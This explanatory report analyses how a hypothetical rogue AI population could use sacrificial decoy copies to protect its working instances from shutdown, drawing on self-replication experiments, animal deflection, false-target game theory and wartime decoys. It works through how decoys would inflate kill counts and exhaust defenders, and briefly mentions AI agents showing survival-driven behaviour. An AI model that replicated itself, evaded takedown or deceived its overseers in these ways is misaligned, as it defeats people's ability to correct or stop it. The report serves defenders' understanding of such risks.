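# Sacrificial decoy copies as a defense for rogue AI populations

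## What a decoy copy is and what defenders would be counting

A sacrificial decoy copy is a running copy of an AI system that a larger group of copies keeps for defenders to find and destroy, so that the others survive. The idea is hypothetical so far and belongs to the study of rogue AI populations, which are copies of one or more AI systems that run, and may reproduce, without authorization from the people responsible for them. Researchers mostly study whether an AI system could spread to new machines and whether anyone could then switch off all the copies. Decoys also make defenders' progress harder to measure. If some of the copies that defenders destroy are decoys, the number destroyed can rise while the copies that matter keep running. Defenders will track that number and will be tempted to treat a rise as progress.

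### Models, copies and takedowns

The AI systems in this report are large language models and the agents built on them. A model's abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The weights are a file, and anyone with that file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, which is called inference. To do more than answer questions, the model also needs a harness, which is software that carries its commands to other programs and brings back the results. An instance is one copy of a model running in this way. Two instances of the same model have identical weights but separate tasks and working memory, and switching one off does not affect the other.

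A takedown is any action by defenders that ends an instance, such as seizing a server or closing an account. The kill count is the number of instances, including decoys, that defenders record as taken down.

One instance can run on a single machine or across several, so counting machines can overstate the number of instances. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, in which each copy was self-contained. The weights (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model), the program that runs them and the harness all sat on one server, so removing that server would remove the copy. By contrast, the AI company Anthropic ran one model jointly across 15 cheap Android TV boxes, according to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*. A defender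 who cleaned all 15 boxes would have ended one instance but might well record 15.

Other copies would carry no weights. TechRadar also describes replicators that use stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI provider's machines, where the provider can end the instance by closing the account. The agents in the Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* are even smaller. They consist of a few text files and rely on a model that runs elsewhere, so copying an agent means copying those files.

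### Working copies, decoys and spares

A working copy is an instance that the population needs in order to keep running, reproduce or pursue its goals. A decoy copy is an instance whose expected use is to be detected or destroyed in place of working copies. Defenders have difficulty distinguishing the two mostly because an instance's expected use may leave no mark on the machine.

Some decoys would be imitations that show the outward signs defenders search for but might run only a small model, or none. They would cost little, and a close look would probably expose them. Other decoys would be complete but expendable copies. These cost as much to run as a working copy. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the hardware at $1–2 an hour for their smaller models and $5–8 for the largest. A complete decoy holds up under inspection because nothing about it is fake, and it can take over as a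 working copy if defenders never come.

Using decoys differs from plain redundancy, in which a population runs more copies than it needs and gains nothing when defenders find one. Suppose two populations have 100 instances each, and defenders destroy 50 in each. In the redundant population, all 100 were working copies, so 50 are left. The other population had 40 working copies and 60 decoys, and the decoys were so much easier to find that all 50 destroyed instances were decoys. All 40 of its working copies survive, even though the kill count is the same for both populations.

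A working copy that carelessly draws attention to itself can look like a decoy from outside. It will also be shut down early, but its shutdown is a real loss to the population. Defenders examining a seized server would have trouble telling which kind they had caught.

A decoy could protect the other copies in three ways. It could draw investigators' attention, with a noisy copy bringing them to one hosting company while a quiet copy runs somewhere else. It could use up defenders' capacity for takedowns. If a team can process five servers a day, each decoy in its queue takes up a fifth of a day. It could also mislead defenders about the other copies. For example, analysts who study a seized decoy could conclude that the whole population runs the same software and tune their searches to match.

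### How close such a population is

A decoy defense matters only if AI systems can copy themselves onto machines that nobody gave them. In work Palisade published in May 2026, Air and colleagues tested this by putting an agent on one machine and a deliberately vulnerable web application on another. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find the login credentials and install a full copy of a model and its harness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The figures below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

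| Model | Released | Runs that produced a responding copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 (33%) |

The rate rose from 6% to 81% over nine months of model releases. The Claude and GPT models run on their makers' servers and could not transfer their own weights, so they installed those of Qwen3.5-122B, a model whose weights anyone can download. The 81% therefore measures skill at breaking into a machine and setting up another model there. The Qwen models did copy themselves, at lower rates of 19% for Qwen3.5-122B and 33% for the smaller Qwen3.6-27B. Starting from one prompt on a machine in Canada, Qwen3.6-27B spread through servers in the United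 States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with each new copy attacking the next machine.

All the targets were weak. Each had a single flaw and none of the firewalls or intrusion detection that a real company might run. Each also stored login credentials where a successful intruder would find them, which Air and colleagues concede is rare in practice, and the agent knew the target's address in advance. Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". O'Reilly thought that sending 100 gigabytes across a company network for every new copy would expose the intruder, but Air and colleagues point out that large transfers are routine wherever people run AI models. Both could be right, because a transfer that stands out on a hospital's network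 might go unnoticed at a company that rents out graphics processors.

In Anthropic's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) estimated in October that small models may be months away from replicating on household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. In their tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got inference running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ar putea ajunge să se copieze singură pe dispozitive conectate* reports that on a virtual network, one model spread a different model to all eight available nodes in four of five attempts. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed every step of replication in sequence, but only in simplified tests. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers had removed some security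 steps from these tests. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman expect such a replicator to double in number over days, with no central point at which anyone could shut it off.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in the post and no security crisis in a small model running on cheap televisions, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports more specific objections from Michael Bailey, who studies botnets (networks of hijacked devices under common control) at Georgia Tech. Bailey expects self-replicating models to arrive eventually, but he objected that the network was an emulation, that the break-in was trivial,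 and that a model split into pieces does not copy itself whole onto each new machine the way a computer worm does. He thinks a real AI botnet might instead install a small coordinating tool on each machine and send it instructions from elsewhere in the network.

Martin's objection is about how alarmed anyone should be in 2026, but Bailey's is more relevant to what defenders would be counting. In a botnet built that way, many infected machines would hold no model, so defenders could clean many of them without ending a single instance.

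Palisade's agents also had no defender working against them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a February report for the Shanghai AI Laboratory, comes closer to including one. It adds a scenario that tests self-replication under persistent threats of termination, with attention to runaway resource use and "survival-driven behaviors". The test is relevant to replacement, in which a model creates new instances to make up for those that defenders take down. Replacement doesn't require decoys, since a model might make ten copies because it expects to lose nine, without singling out any of them for defenders to find.

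In work from May 2026, the evaluation group METR studied whether a rogue population could get started inside four of the companies that build the models. According to Robert Wiblin's video about the study, it concluded that models had the means, motive and opportunity to begin "minimal rogue deployments" at all four. David Rein, who probed Anthropic's defenses from the inside, found overly broad permissions and cloud jobs that no monitor covered. Rein also found that the models were so bad at key parts of the process that they could not yet do meaningful damage. Deployments that small would be poorly suited to using decoys anyway, because they would have only a handful of instances and few to sacrifice.

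Decoy copies are a projection from precedents in biology, war and computer security. Nobody appears to have reported a self-sustaining rogue AI population in the wild, with or without decoys. When Palisade published, O'Reilly knew of no case of a language model copying itself this way outside the laboratory. In October, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told reporters that the likelihood of autonomous spread was still unknown but above zero. The closest case to a sacrificed copy comes from an evaluation that went wrong in July 2026. According to AND Magazine's *Part 2*, some OpenAI agents recruited others to end their own runs and gather information for the group.

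### What a takedown campaign would consist of

Much of a campaign would be ordinary security work, starting with the traces that replication leaves. Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual activity on graphics processors, new inference programs and network scans. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers think defenders have an advantage because a worm has to balance stealth against speed of replication, and a population that grows fast is more visible.

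Defenders' next step depends on how the copy is built. A hosting company can shut down a server, and an AI provider can cancel an account. For household devices, Anthropic suggests that internet providers notify customers whose devices are infected and limit them to a short list of safe websites. Engadget reports that this worked well against Mirai, a botnet of routers and cameras that knocked much of the web offline for many users in 2016. Bailey advises patching devices, isolating them and using good passwords. Those measures leave copies fewer places to run but don't add to the kill count, so a campaign could be going well with few kills.

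The most extreme measures would operate on a planetary scale. Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND examined three of them in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (November 2025): a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialized AI tools that defenders would release against the rogue system. Decoys would give working copies little cover from a pulse or a shutdown, because neither targets individual instances, though the damage to everyone else would make both a last resort. AI tools that hunt for instances one by one could spend their effort on decoys just as easily as human investigators could.

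Decoys could therefore weaken only selective takedowns, which are also the only ones that produce a count. Hosting companies would report servers, AI providers would report accounts, and internet providers would report households. One self-contained copy on a rented machine might be counted twice, once as the server and once as the account used to pay for it. Defenders could correct this double counting by comparing records, but they would need evidence about the instances themselves to find out how many of those they had shut down were decoys.

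## Drawing the attack: shed limbs and look-alikes in animals

A decoy copy that attracted investigators would protect its population roughly as a shed tail protects a lizard. Biologists call a trait deflective if it changes where a predator first makes contact and so makes the prey more likely to survive. *What is known and what is not yet known about deflection* (Humphreys and Ruxton, 2018) reviews the evidence across the animal kingdom. Some of that evidence shows both how many attacks an expendable part draws and how many lives it saves. Ecologists have also argued for decades over what they can conclude from counting damaged animals, and defenders would face a similar problem when counting the copies they had shut down.

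### How a strike goes astray

Deflection happens late in an attack, after the predator has detected the prey, recognized it and closed in. The predator must then choose where to strike, often with very little time. If something expendable, such as a wing edge or a tail, is easier to notice or seize than the vital parts, the predator tends to strike there, and the prey escapes while the predator is busy with it.

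Humphreys and Ruxton describe two reasons a predator might strike the wrong place. A bright or moving part may stimulate its senses more than the rest of the body does, which they call perceptual exploitation. Or the predator may misidentify what it sees, as when a spider takes a butterfly's hind end for its head because the hind wings have false antennae. They treat these as two ends of a continuum and prefer the first explanation where both fit, because it assumes less about what the predator is thinking. Perceptual exploitation would also be easier for an AI population to use, since a noisy copy could draw investigators just by setting off alarms first, even if nobody mistook it for anything important.

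The prey still has to get away after contact and survive the damage. Humphreys and Ruxton suspect that deflection is rare because few animals meet both conditions. Its success also depends on the attacker. In one experiment they review, treefrog tadpoles that grew up with chemical cues from dragonfly larvae developed larger, redder tails, while those that grew up with cues from fish developed shallow, colorless ones. A dragonfly larva waits in ambush and can hardly give chase if it misses, but a fish can turn around and try again. In other experiments, frog tadpoles were about three times as likely to survive a dragonfly larva's strike on the tail as one on the body. A decoy copy would likewise protect its population best against defenders who were slow to strike again.

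### Dropping a tail

Some animals detach a body part when it is attacked, a behavior called autotomy. *Shake it off*, a review of autotomy in marine invertebrates, gives the usual definition, in which an outside stress triggers the shedding, the nervous system controls it, and the part breaks off at a predictable point. *Tail autotomy works as a pre‐capture defense by deflecting attacks* (Naidenov and Allen, 2021) reports that autotomy has evolved independently at least nine times. Lizards are the best-studied case.

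A lizard's tail usually breaks at a weak point within a vertebra, which the lizard splits by contracting its muscles. The detached tail then writhes, drawing the predator's attention away from the lizard. Cromie and Chapple (2012), in *Impact of Tail Loss on the Behaviour and Locomotor Performance*, found that in two Australian skink species, longer shed tails traveled farther but did not keep moving for longer.

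A laboratory experiment by Cooper and Vitt, which Naidenov and Allen summarize, gives the clearest measurement of the benefit. Scarlet kingsnakes attacked young skinks whose tails were either their natural bright blue or painted black to match the body. The snakes attacked the tail in 50% of trials with blue tails and in 7% of trials with black ones. Every skink bitten on the tail shed it and escaped, and the snakes ate every skink they bit on the body. The color alone therefore raised survival per attack from 7% to 50%.

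A bright tail also makes a lizard easier to find. Cooper and Vitt modeled this and concluded that evolution can still favor the color if it improves the odds of escape enough. In their snake results, deaths fell from 93 to 50 per 100 attacks, so a blue-tailed skink could suffer up to 1.86 times as many attacks before the color increased its risk of being eaten. This calculation leaves out the harm of losing the tail.

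The snakes in that experiment were already holding the tail when it broke. Naidenov and Allen tested whether a tail can also work if it comes off before the predator arrives. They had 34 pet dogs chase a rope "snake" across a park. When a dog was about a meter behind, the tail detached at a Velcro joint and stayed where it was. In 106 chases, the dogs attacked the abandoned tail 37 times, 26 times when it was blue and 11 times when it was a green that blended into the grass. Doubling the tail's length made no difference, which counts against the rival idea that a predator accepts the tail as a smaller meal. Pet dogs may be a poor test of that idea, though, because they are fed at home.

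Losing a tail can slow an animal's movement, change its behavior, and lower its survival and reproduction, according to *To cut a long tail short*, Bateman and Fleming's (2009) review of two decades of research. In Cromie and Chapple's study, skinks sprinted 28–39% more slowly without their tails, but only at the temperature where they normally run best. Fox (1998), in *Sexual dimorphism in the ease of tail autotomy*, cites conflicting studies on how tail loss affects speed. Many species also store fat in their tails. *The tailless gecko gets the worm* also lists lower social standing and reduced growth and reproduction among the effects of tail loss.

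The best field evidence on survival after tail loss comes from Taiwan. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Tail regeneration after autotomy revives survival*, made 20,552 captures of 11,415 green-spotted grass lizards over seven years. In the breeding season, 81% of males with intact tails survived from one month to the next, compared with 47% of males that had recently lost theirs. For females, the figures were 79% and 57%. Once the tail had regrown, survival returned to about 82% in both sexes. However, more than half of the few earlier field studies had found that losing a tail did not reduce survival.

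### Decoys on a spider's web

A decoy copy would be a separate object, so it is more like the lures that some orb-weaving spiders build. *Cyclosa mulmeinensis* wraps prey remains and egg sacs in silk and hangs the packets in a vertical line above and below where it sits. Ling Tseng and I-Min Tso studied the species on an island off Taiwan and published their results in 2009. According to Live Science's *Spider Builds Body Double to Catch Prey*, they confirmed that the packets match the spider's body in size and color, then set up video cameras in front of webs to record attacks by wasps, the spider's main predators.

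Wasps were twice as likely to attack webs with two or more packets as webs with one or none. Softpedia's *Wild Spider Can Create Decoys of Itself* quotes Tso as saying this was a surprise. But on the decorated webs the wasps mostly struck the packets, and the spiders themselves were attacked only 40 percent as often as spiders on plain webs.

Live Science calls the resulting advantage slight. That makes sense if the 40 percent is a rate per attack. Assuming that a group of plain webs receives 100 attacks, all on spiders, the same number of decorated webs would receive 200, of which 80 would hit spiders and 120 would hit decoys. The spiders' risk would fall by 20%. If the 40 percent were a rate per web, their risk would fall by 60%, which is more than a slight advantage. Under the per-attack reading, someone who counted only strikes would think the wasps were doing twice as well, even though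 they were hitting fewer spiders.

The same arithmetic applies to any decoy that attracts attention. It helps only if the factor by which attacks increase, multiplied by the share that still reaches the real target, is less than one. If decoys tripled the number of takedowns, an AI population would gain only if the decoys absorbed more than two-thirds of those takedowns.

A decoy's appearance doesn't show what it is for. Other *Cyclosa* spiders build a much larger spider-shaped figure, and the researchers quoted in ANU Reporter's *Tropical spiders build giant doppelgangers to survive* think it may frighten predators away as well as divert their attacks. These two functions would have opposite effects on the number of attacks.

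### Markings, and attackers that learn

The evidence is weaker for animals that only carry a misleading mark. Many butterflies have eyespots near the edges of their wings, where a bird could tear off a piece without killing them. Humphreys and Ruxton found that several studies showed no misdirection at all, and that even in some of the supportive studies most predators were not deceived. In one case the eyespots worked only in dim light with a strong ultraviolet component. The reviewers do not conclude that butterfly eyespots evolved to deflect attacks. They find the evidence for false heads more convincing, partly because jumping spiders shown stationary virtual prey struck at whichever end looked like a head.

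Fish show a similar gap between the laboratory and the wild. Small eyespots on artificial prey deflected the attacks of sticklebacks that had no experience of predators, but young coral reef fish with larger natural eyespots survived no better than others. *A matador-like predator diversion strategy driven by conspicuous colouration in guppies* reports a stronger result from an experiment with robotic guppies. Guppies blacken their irises when they meet a predator, which draws the strike toward the head. Although the head is not expendable, the guppy pivots out of the way once the predator has committed to the strike.

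A lure also has to suit its target's senses. Humphreys and Ruxton report that young skinks on different Japanese islands have vivid blue tails where weasels or snakes hunt them, since both can see blue. Where only snakes hunt them, the tails reflect much more ultraviolet, which weasels can't see. On islands where birds are the main predators, the tails are a camouflaged brown. For defenders, this suggests that decoys would distort some kinds of evidence more than others. A copy that produced conspicuous network traffic would draw investigators who monitored traffic but might not mislead those who followed payments.

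Predators should evolve or learn to ignore a trick that makes them lose meals. Humphreys and Ruxton suggest that deflection survives mainly against generalists, which meet any one kind of prey too seldom to adapt. They expect it to work less well when a predator meets the same trick many times in a short period, as it would with prey that live in groups. Researchers have shown such habituation to displays that startle predators but have not yet tested it for deflection. If predators also habituate to deflection, an AI population that put out many similar decoys would give defenders practice at recognizing them. Humphreys and Ruxton make an exception for fast prey, which may leave even an experienced predator no time to tell a false head from a real one. Practice might likewise not help a defender who had to act at once.

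### What a lost tail measures

Ecologists rarely see predators attack lizards, but they can easily count broken and regrown tails. For much of the twentieth century, they took a high frequency of lost tails as a sign of heavy predation. Medel, Marquet and colleagues (1990), in *Depredación sobre lagartijas en Chile central*, trace the use of such figures back to Haldane and Huxley in 1927. Vitt, Congdon and Dickson (1977), in *Adaptive Strategies and Energetics of Tail Autonomy in Lizards*, found broken tails in 52–74% of the animals in four species and instead took this as a sign that autotomy, or shedding the tail, works.

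A lost tail is evidence of a failed attack. Schoener (1979), in *Inferring the Properties of Predation and Other Injury‐Producing Agents from Injury Frequencies*, worked out what such injuries imply about predators. In a simple version of the argument, each lizard suffers *i* attacks a year, each attack kills with probability *e*, and every lizard that survives an attack loses its tail. If *b* lizards hatch each year and nothing else kills them, a stable population contains *b*/*i* lizards with intact tails, because a lizard leaves that group at its first attack whether it lives or dies. The whole population numbers *b*/(*ei*), because only a fraction *e* of attacks kill. Dividing the first number by the second cancels the attack rate and leaves *e*, so the share of lizards with intact tails equals the predators' success rate.

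Suppose 100 lizards hatch each year and 40% of attacks succeed. The population settles at 250 with one attack per lizard per year, and at 125 with two. In both cases 60% of the lizards have lost their tails, so the share with lost tails, which was supposed to measure predation, stays the same even though predation has doubled and the population has halved.

To fix this, Schoener proposed measuring survival as well. If *S* is the share of animals that survive a given period and *I* is the share with injuries, the intensity of attack is −ln(*S*)/(1 − *I*). Medel and colleagues applied this to five species of Chilean lizard. The share with damaged tails varied only from 47% to 57%, but the estimated intensity ranged from 1.92 to 4.30. At their higher site, the species with fewer damaged tails was under heavier attack.

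Real lizards also die of other causes, which makes a low figure especially hard to interpret. If other causes kill lizards at rate *m*, the share with lost tails becomes *i*(1 − *e*)/(*i* + *m*). The table is for a hypothetical 100 lizards hatching each year, with *m* set at 1 per lizard per year.

| Attacks per lizard per year | Attacks that kill | Lizards alive | Lizards with lost tails |
|---|---|---|---|
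| 0.1 | 50% | 95 | 5% |
| 2 | 93% | 35 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 83 | 60% |

The first two populations have the same share of lost tails, although predators rarely attack one and have killed much of the other. *Frequency of tail loss reflects variation in predation levels* (Bateman and Fleming, 2011) reports something similar in brown anoles. Regrown tails were found on 4% of anoles at a site with no cats, 7% at a site with feral cats, and 25% at a site with pet cats. The difference between the first two sites was not statistically significant. The feral cats caught anoles to eat them, whereas the well-fed pet cats played with theirs and let more escape.

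Laboratory trials support this. In *Experimental evidence that high population frequencies of lizard tail autotomy indicate inefficient predation*, Medel, Jiménez and colleagues (1988) exposed lizards to three predators. The falcon succeeded in every attack, while 10–20% of the lizards escaped a snake and a larger lizard by dropping their tails. In the wild, such an efficient falcon would leave no tailless survivors to count. Jaksić and Greene reported in 1984 that tail loss and predation intensity were uncorrelated in field data. In Taiwan, Lin and colleagues found that lizards survived less well in the breeding season when cattle egrets were abundant, yet egret numbers were unrelated to tail loss. The smaller shrikes and kestrels did leave tailless survivors, but tail loss rose with their numbers only in the breeding season and fell with their numbers during the rest of the year.

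Injuries can also have causes other than predators. Vervust, Van Dongen and colleagues (2009), in *The mystery of the missing toes*, found that 55% of lizards on one Adriatic island were missing toes, compared with 13% on another. The island with more missing toes had less predation but about three times as many lizards per hectare, and the researchers attributed the injuries to fights between lizards. Emberts, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Cut your losses*, showed that insects can improve their survival by dropping a limb that is already injured, so a missing leg doesn't necessarily mean that a predator grabbed it.

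Tail loss carries some information about predators. Cooper, Pérez-Mellado and Vitt (2004), in *Ease and effectiveness of costly autotomy vary with predation intensity*, found that lizards from populations under heavier predation shed their tails more readily. Pafilis, Foufopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Tail Shedding in Island Lizards*, found an almost perfect correlation between tail loss in the field and how readily each kind of lizard shed its tail in the laboratory. A high count of lost tails may therefore reflect a history of predation more than current attacks. The count is too ambiguous to use alone. Tyler, Winchell and Revell (2016), in *Tails of the City*, found more lost tails among Puerto Rican anoles in cities than in forests, but could not tell whether urban predators attacked more often or just less effectively.

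A destroyed decoy is like a lost tail, because the strike landed but the population's working copies survived. A kill count that includes decoys therefore counts failed strikes as successes. Ecologists examine survivors and seldom see the dead, whereas defenders would have records of the copies they destroyed and know little about the ones that survived. Schoener's result suggests that neither kind of record is enough on its own.

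### How a copy differs from a tail

A lizard has only one tail. Tyler and colleagues report that it regrows in a few weeks, with a rod of cartilage in place of the lost vertebrae. The cartilage cannot break off as the original tail did, so a second break has to occur nearer the body. Lin and colleagues recaptured some lizards that had lost a regrown tail this way, but each loss leaves less tail for the next. An AI population could keep many decoys at once and, judging by Palisade's experiments, replace them within hours if it could find the machines. The animal evidence therefore probably understates how long such a population could keep diverting attacks.

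The comparison with animals may also understate the risk of giving something up. A snake can't use a shed tail to find the lizard, but a seized server might hold login credentials, payment records or messages to other copies that could lead investigators to the instances the decoy was supposed to protect. Investigators can also share what they find, while each snake has to learn about blue tails for itself.

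Whole animals do sometimes die for others, as a honeybee does when it stings a mammal, but a lizard's tail has no goals of its own that could conflict with the lizard's. A complete decoy would be a working agent with the same weights as the copies it protected. If being destroyed would frustrate any of its goals, it might try to avoid being found, which would make it a poor decoy.

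## Absorbing takedowns: false targets that use up limited effort

Decoy copies could protect a rogue population by being numerous, even if they do nothing to attract attention. Each takedown takes effort, perhaps an analyst's afternoon or a legal request to a hosting company, and effort used on a decoy can't go toward removing a working copy. Saturation begins when there are more targets than defenders can act against.

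### A worked example

Suppose a population has enough resources to run either 24 working copies, or 20 working copies and 80 decoys that each use one-twentieth of what a working copy uses. Defenders have located every instance and can take down 30 before the population can replace its losses.

Without decoys, defenders end all 24 working copies and have 6 takedowns to spare. With decoys that nobody can tell from working copies, they have 100 candidates, 20 of them working copies, and must pick 30 at random. On average, they end 6 working copies and 14 survive. Total takedowns rise from 24 to 30, even though defenders end 18 fewer working copies.

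Defenders do better if they can recognize and ignore some of the decoys. The table assumes they never dismiss a working copy by mistake.

| Decoys recognized | Candidates left | Working copies that survive, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 14 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 |
| 75% | 40 | 5 |
| 90% | 28 | 0 |

If defenders recognize 40 decoys, the population loses only 4 more working copies. If they recognize another 30, it would lose the remaining 10, because defenders would then have as many takedowns as there are candidates left. Without recognizing any decoys, defenders would need 100 takedowns to remove every working copy.

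Inspection also takes effort. If inspecting an instance took a tenth of the effort of a takedown, checking all 100 would take as much effort as 10 takedowns. If defenders recognized 90% of the decoys, they would have 20 takedowns left for 28 candidates, and about 6 working copies would survive. If they mistook a tenth of the working copies for decoys, those 2 copies would survive however many takedowns were left.

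The example depends on decoys needing few resources. If they were complete copies, the same budget would support 20 working copies and only 4 decoys, and 30 takedowns would be enough to remove all 24. Saturation therefore favors imitations that use few resources, even though they are easier to recognize.

### Games between an owner and an attacker

Operations researchers have studied false targets as a way to protect infrastructure and military sites. Their papers call the side with the decoys the defender. In a takedown campaign, that would be the rogue population, so "owner" and "attacker" are less confusing names for the two sides.

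*False targets efficiency in defense strategy* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) models an owner who divides a resource between protecting a single genuine object and deploying false targets that the attacker can't distinguish from it. The attacker decides how many targets to attack. Attacking more targets makes it more likely that the genuine one is included, but leaves less effort for each.

The model uses a contest success function, which turns the two sides' efforts into a probability that an attack succeeds. In a common form, an attack with effort *a* against protection *p* succeeds with probability *aᵐ*/(*aᵐ* + *pᵐ*). The exponent *m* measures how strongly the outcome favors the side that puts in more effort.

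Suppose an attacker faces ten targets, only one of them genuine, and has five times as much effort available as the owner has put into protection. If *m* is 2, attacking one target at random destroys the genuine object 10% of the time, attacking five does so 25% of the time, and attacking all ten 20% of the time. If *m* is 1, attacking all ten is best and succeeds 33% of the time. Defenders taking down rogue copies should therefore spread their effort widely where a small effort per target often works, as with a cooperative hosting company. Where small efforts fail, they should concentrate on fewer targets and accept that they will miss some.

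Levitin and Hausken find the best number of false targets and the best number of attacks together, in a game where each side anticipates the other. They assume that both sides are fully rational and have complete information. People trying to take down a rogue population would have much less information, since they might not know how many instances existed or what resources the population had.

A later paper, *Is it wise to protect false targets?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2011), considers false targets that are much easier to destroy than genuine ones. In many cases the attacker does better by attacking twice, first using minimal effort to destroy as many false targets as possible and then dividing the remaining effort among the targets that survive. Defenders could imitate this with a low-effort first measure, such as an automated abuse report to every host, and save close work for whatever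 was still running. Most of the copies shut down in the first round would then be decoys. The owner can respond by protecting some of the false targets, and *Is it wise to leave some false targets unprotected?* (Levitin and Hausken, 2013) analyzes this case. Protected decoys require more resources, which weakens their original advantage.

The value of false targets also depends on how many losses the owner can tolerate. *Protection vs. false targets in series systems* (Hausken and Levitin, 2009) covers a system that fails if any genuine element is destroyed. *False targets vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2009) covers elements that work in parallel, so the owner can also invest in spares. In the worked example, 30 random takedowns among 100 instances have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of ending all 20 working copies, but a better than 99.9% chance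 of ending at least one. Decoys would therefore do little for a population that needed every working copy, or for a single model spread across 15 TV boxes, like the one Anthropic tested, if losing any one box stopped it.

### Looking between shots

Defenders can also save effort by checking the result of one takedown before ordering the next. Glazebrook and Washburn (2004) review the mathematics of this for weapons in *Shoot-Look-Shoot*. If a shot kills with probability 0.9, firing twice at a target gives a 99% chance of a kill. Firing the second shot only if the target survived the first gives the same 99% but uses 1.1 shots on average. For the 100 instances in the worked example, looking would cut takedown attempts from 200 to about 110. But 88 of the 110 would still go to decoys, because checking whether an instance is dead doesn't show whether it was a decoy.

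Glazebrook and Washburn's general model gives each target a value and each shot a probability of destroying each target. The marksman tries to maximize the total value destroyed. Looks can be unreliable, so after each report the marksman uses Bayes' theorem to update the probability that the target is still alive. Glazebrook and Washburn prove that if all targets and all shots are identical, always firing at the target most likely to be alive maximizes the expected number of kills.

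They don't include decoys, but a decoy would behave like a target that was dead from the start, since shooting it achieves nothing. Defenders would then always act against the instance most likely to be a working copy that is still running. In the worked example, that chance starts at 20% for each candidate. After one takedown attempt that works 90% of the time, with no report of the result, it falls to 2%, so the next attempt should go to an untouched candidate.

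The rule can fail when shots differ. In one of their examples, the stronger shot is certain to kill target A and has a 90% chance against target B, while the weaker shot has a 90% chance against A and can't hurt B. Firing the stronger shot first kills A but leaves only the shot that can't hurt B, for a total of one kill. Firing the weaker shot at A first, then the stronger one at B, or at A if it survived, yields 1.81 kills on average. Defenders might likewise try a provider's routine account closure first and save a court order that works on any host.

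When looking has a cost, a doubtful target may not be worth even a look. In another of their examples, a target is worth 64 and a look costs 8. One kind of shot costs 8 and kills with probability 50%, and another costs 3 and kills with probability 20%. If the target is certainly alive, the marksman should fire both, look, and repeat until it is dead. The marksman should leave the target alone if the chance that it is alive is below about 23%, and look first if the chance is just above 26%. With the same values and costs, defenders in the worked example would do best to ignore every candidate, since each has only a 20% chance of being a working copy. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how decoys could protect a population by making each takedown not worth its cost, even when defenders still had takedowns left.

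All of this assumes that removed targets stay removed and that no new ones appear, which would not be true of a population that replaced its losses.

### Fires, dummy factories and wooden launchers

After German bombers nearly destroyed Coventry in November 1940, Britain began building decoy fires outside its cities. The program extended earlier work under Colonel John Turner, who had set up dummy airfields and factories. The new "Starfish" sites combined fires and lights to look like a burning town from the air. They stood about four miles from the places they protected, and crews ran them from nearby bunkers. By the end of the war, 237 decoys protected 81 towns and cities. Each bomber that emptied its load over a decoy used up part of a limited supply of bombs and had none left to drop on the city.

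Germany built a dummy steelworks with crude sheds, chimneys and a gasometer 10 kilometers from the real Krupp works in Essen. It only had to be convincing in the dark, because the British bombers came at night.

Ukraine used the same idea in 2022 with wooden replicas of HIMARS, the US-supplied truck-mounted rocket launchers. According to the Kyiv Independent's summary of a *Washington Post* report, an anonymous Ukrainian official said that the replicas had drawn at least 10 Kalibr cruise missiles within a few weeks, and that Ukraine then expanded production. Promote Ukraine adds that Russian spotters could not distinguish the replicas from real launchers through a drone's camera. AlterNet's *How Ukraine's 'fleet of decoys' have 'outfoxed' Russian forces* (2022) notes that the *Post* relied on interviews with senior American and Ukrainian officials and on photographs of the replicas. The photographs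 are good evidence that the replicas existed, but the missile count comes from Ukraine, which had an interest in reporting a high figure.

The replicas may also have distorted Russia's kill count. Promote Ukraine quotes an American diplomat as saying, "They've claimed to have hit more HIMARS than we have even sent." The *Post* suggested that destroyed replicas might partly explain those claims, although propaganda or double counting could also explain them. NATO's claims after its 1999 air campaign in Kosovo raised similar questions. A total higher than the number delivered must be wrong, but defenders counting AI instances would have no delivery records to check their total against.

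### Imitation drones and the interception rate

The best numbers come from Russia's drone attacks on Ukraine, where decoys fly alongside the weapons they protect. The main weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that explodes on impact. The Associated Press' *Operation False Target* reported in November 2024 that Russia had devised the decoy plan in late 2022. The decoys, some stuffed with rags or foam, look the same on radar as armed drones. "We only find out after it's shot down," a Ukrainian sharpshooter told the news agency. Ukraine can't risk ignoring any of them, so it tries to jam or shoot down every one.

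A Gerbera, a common decoy, costs $2,000–3,000 and a Shahed attack drone costs $50,000–70,000, according to Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026), so the decoy costs about a twentieth as much as the weapon, or less. Frontliner also reports that Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026, and that decoys made up 35–40% of large attacks by the middle of the year. In October 2025, a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman had put their share at 40%, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*.

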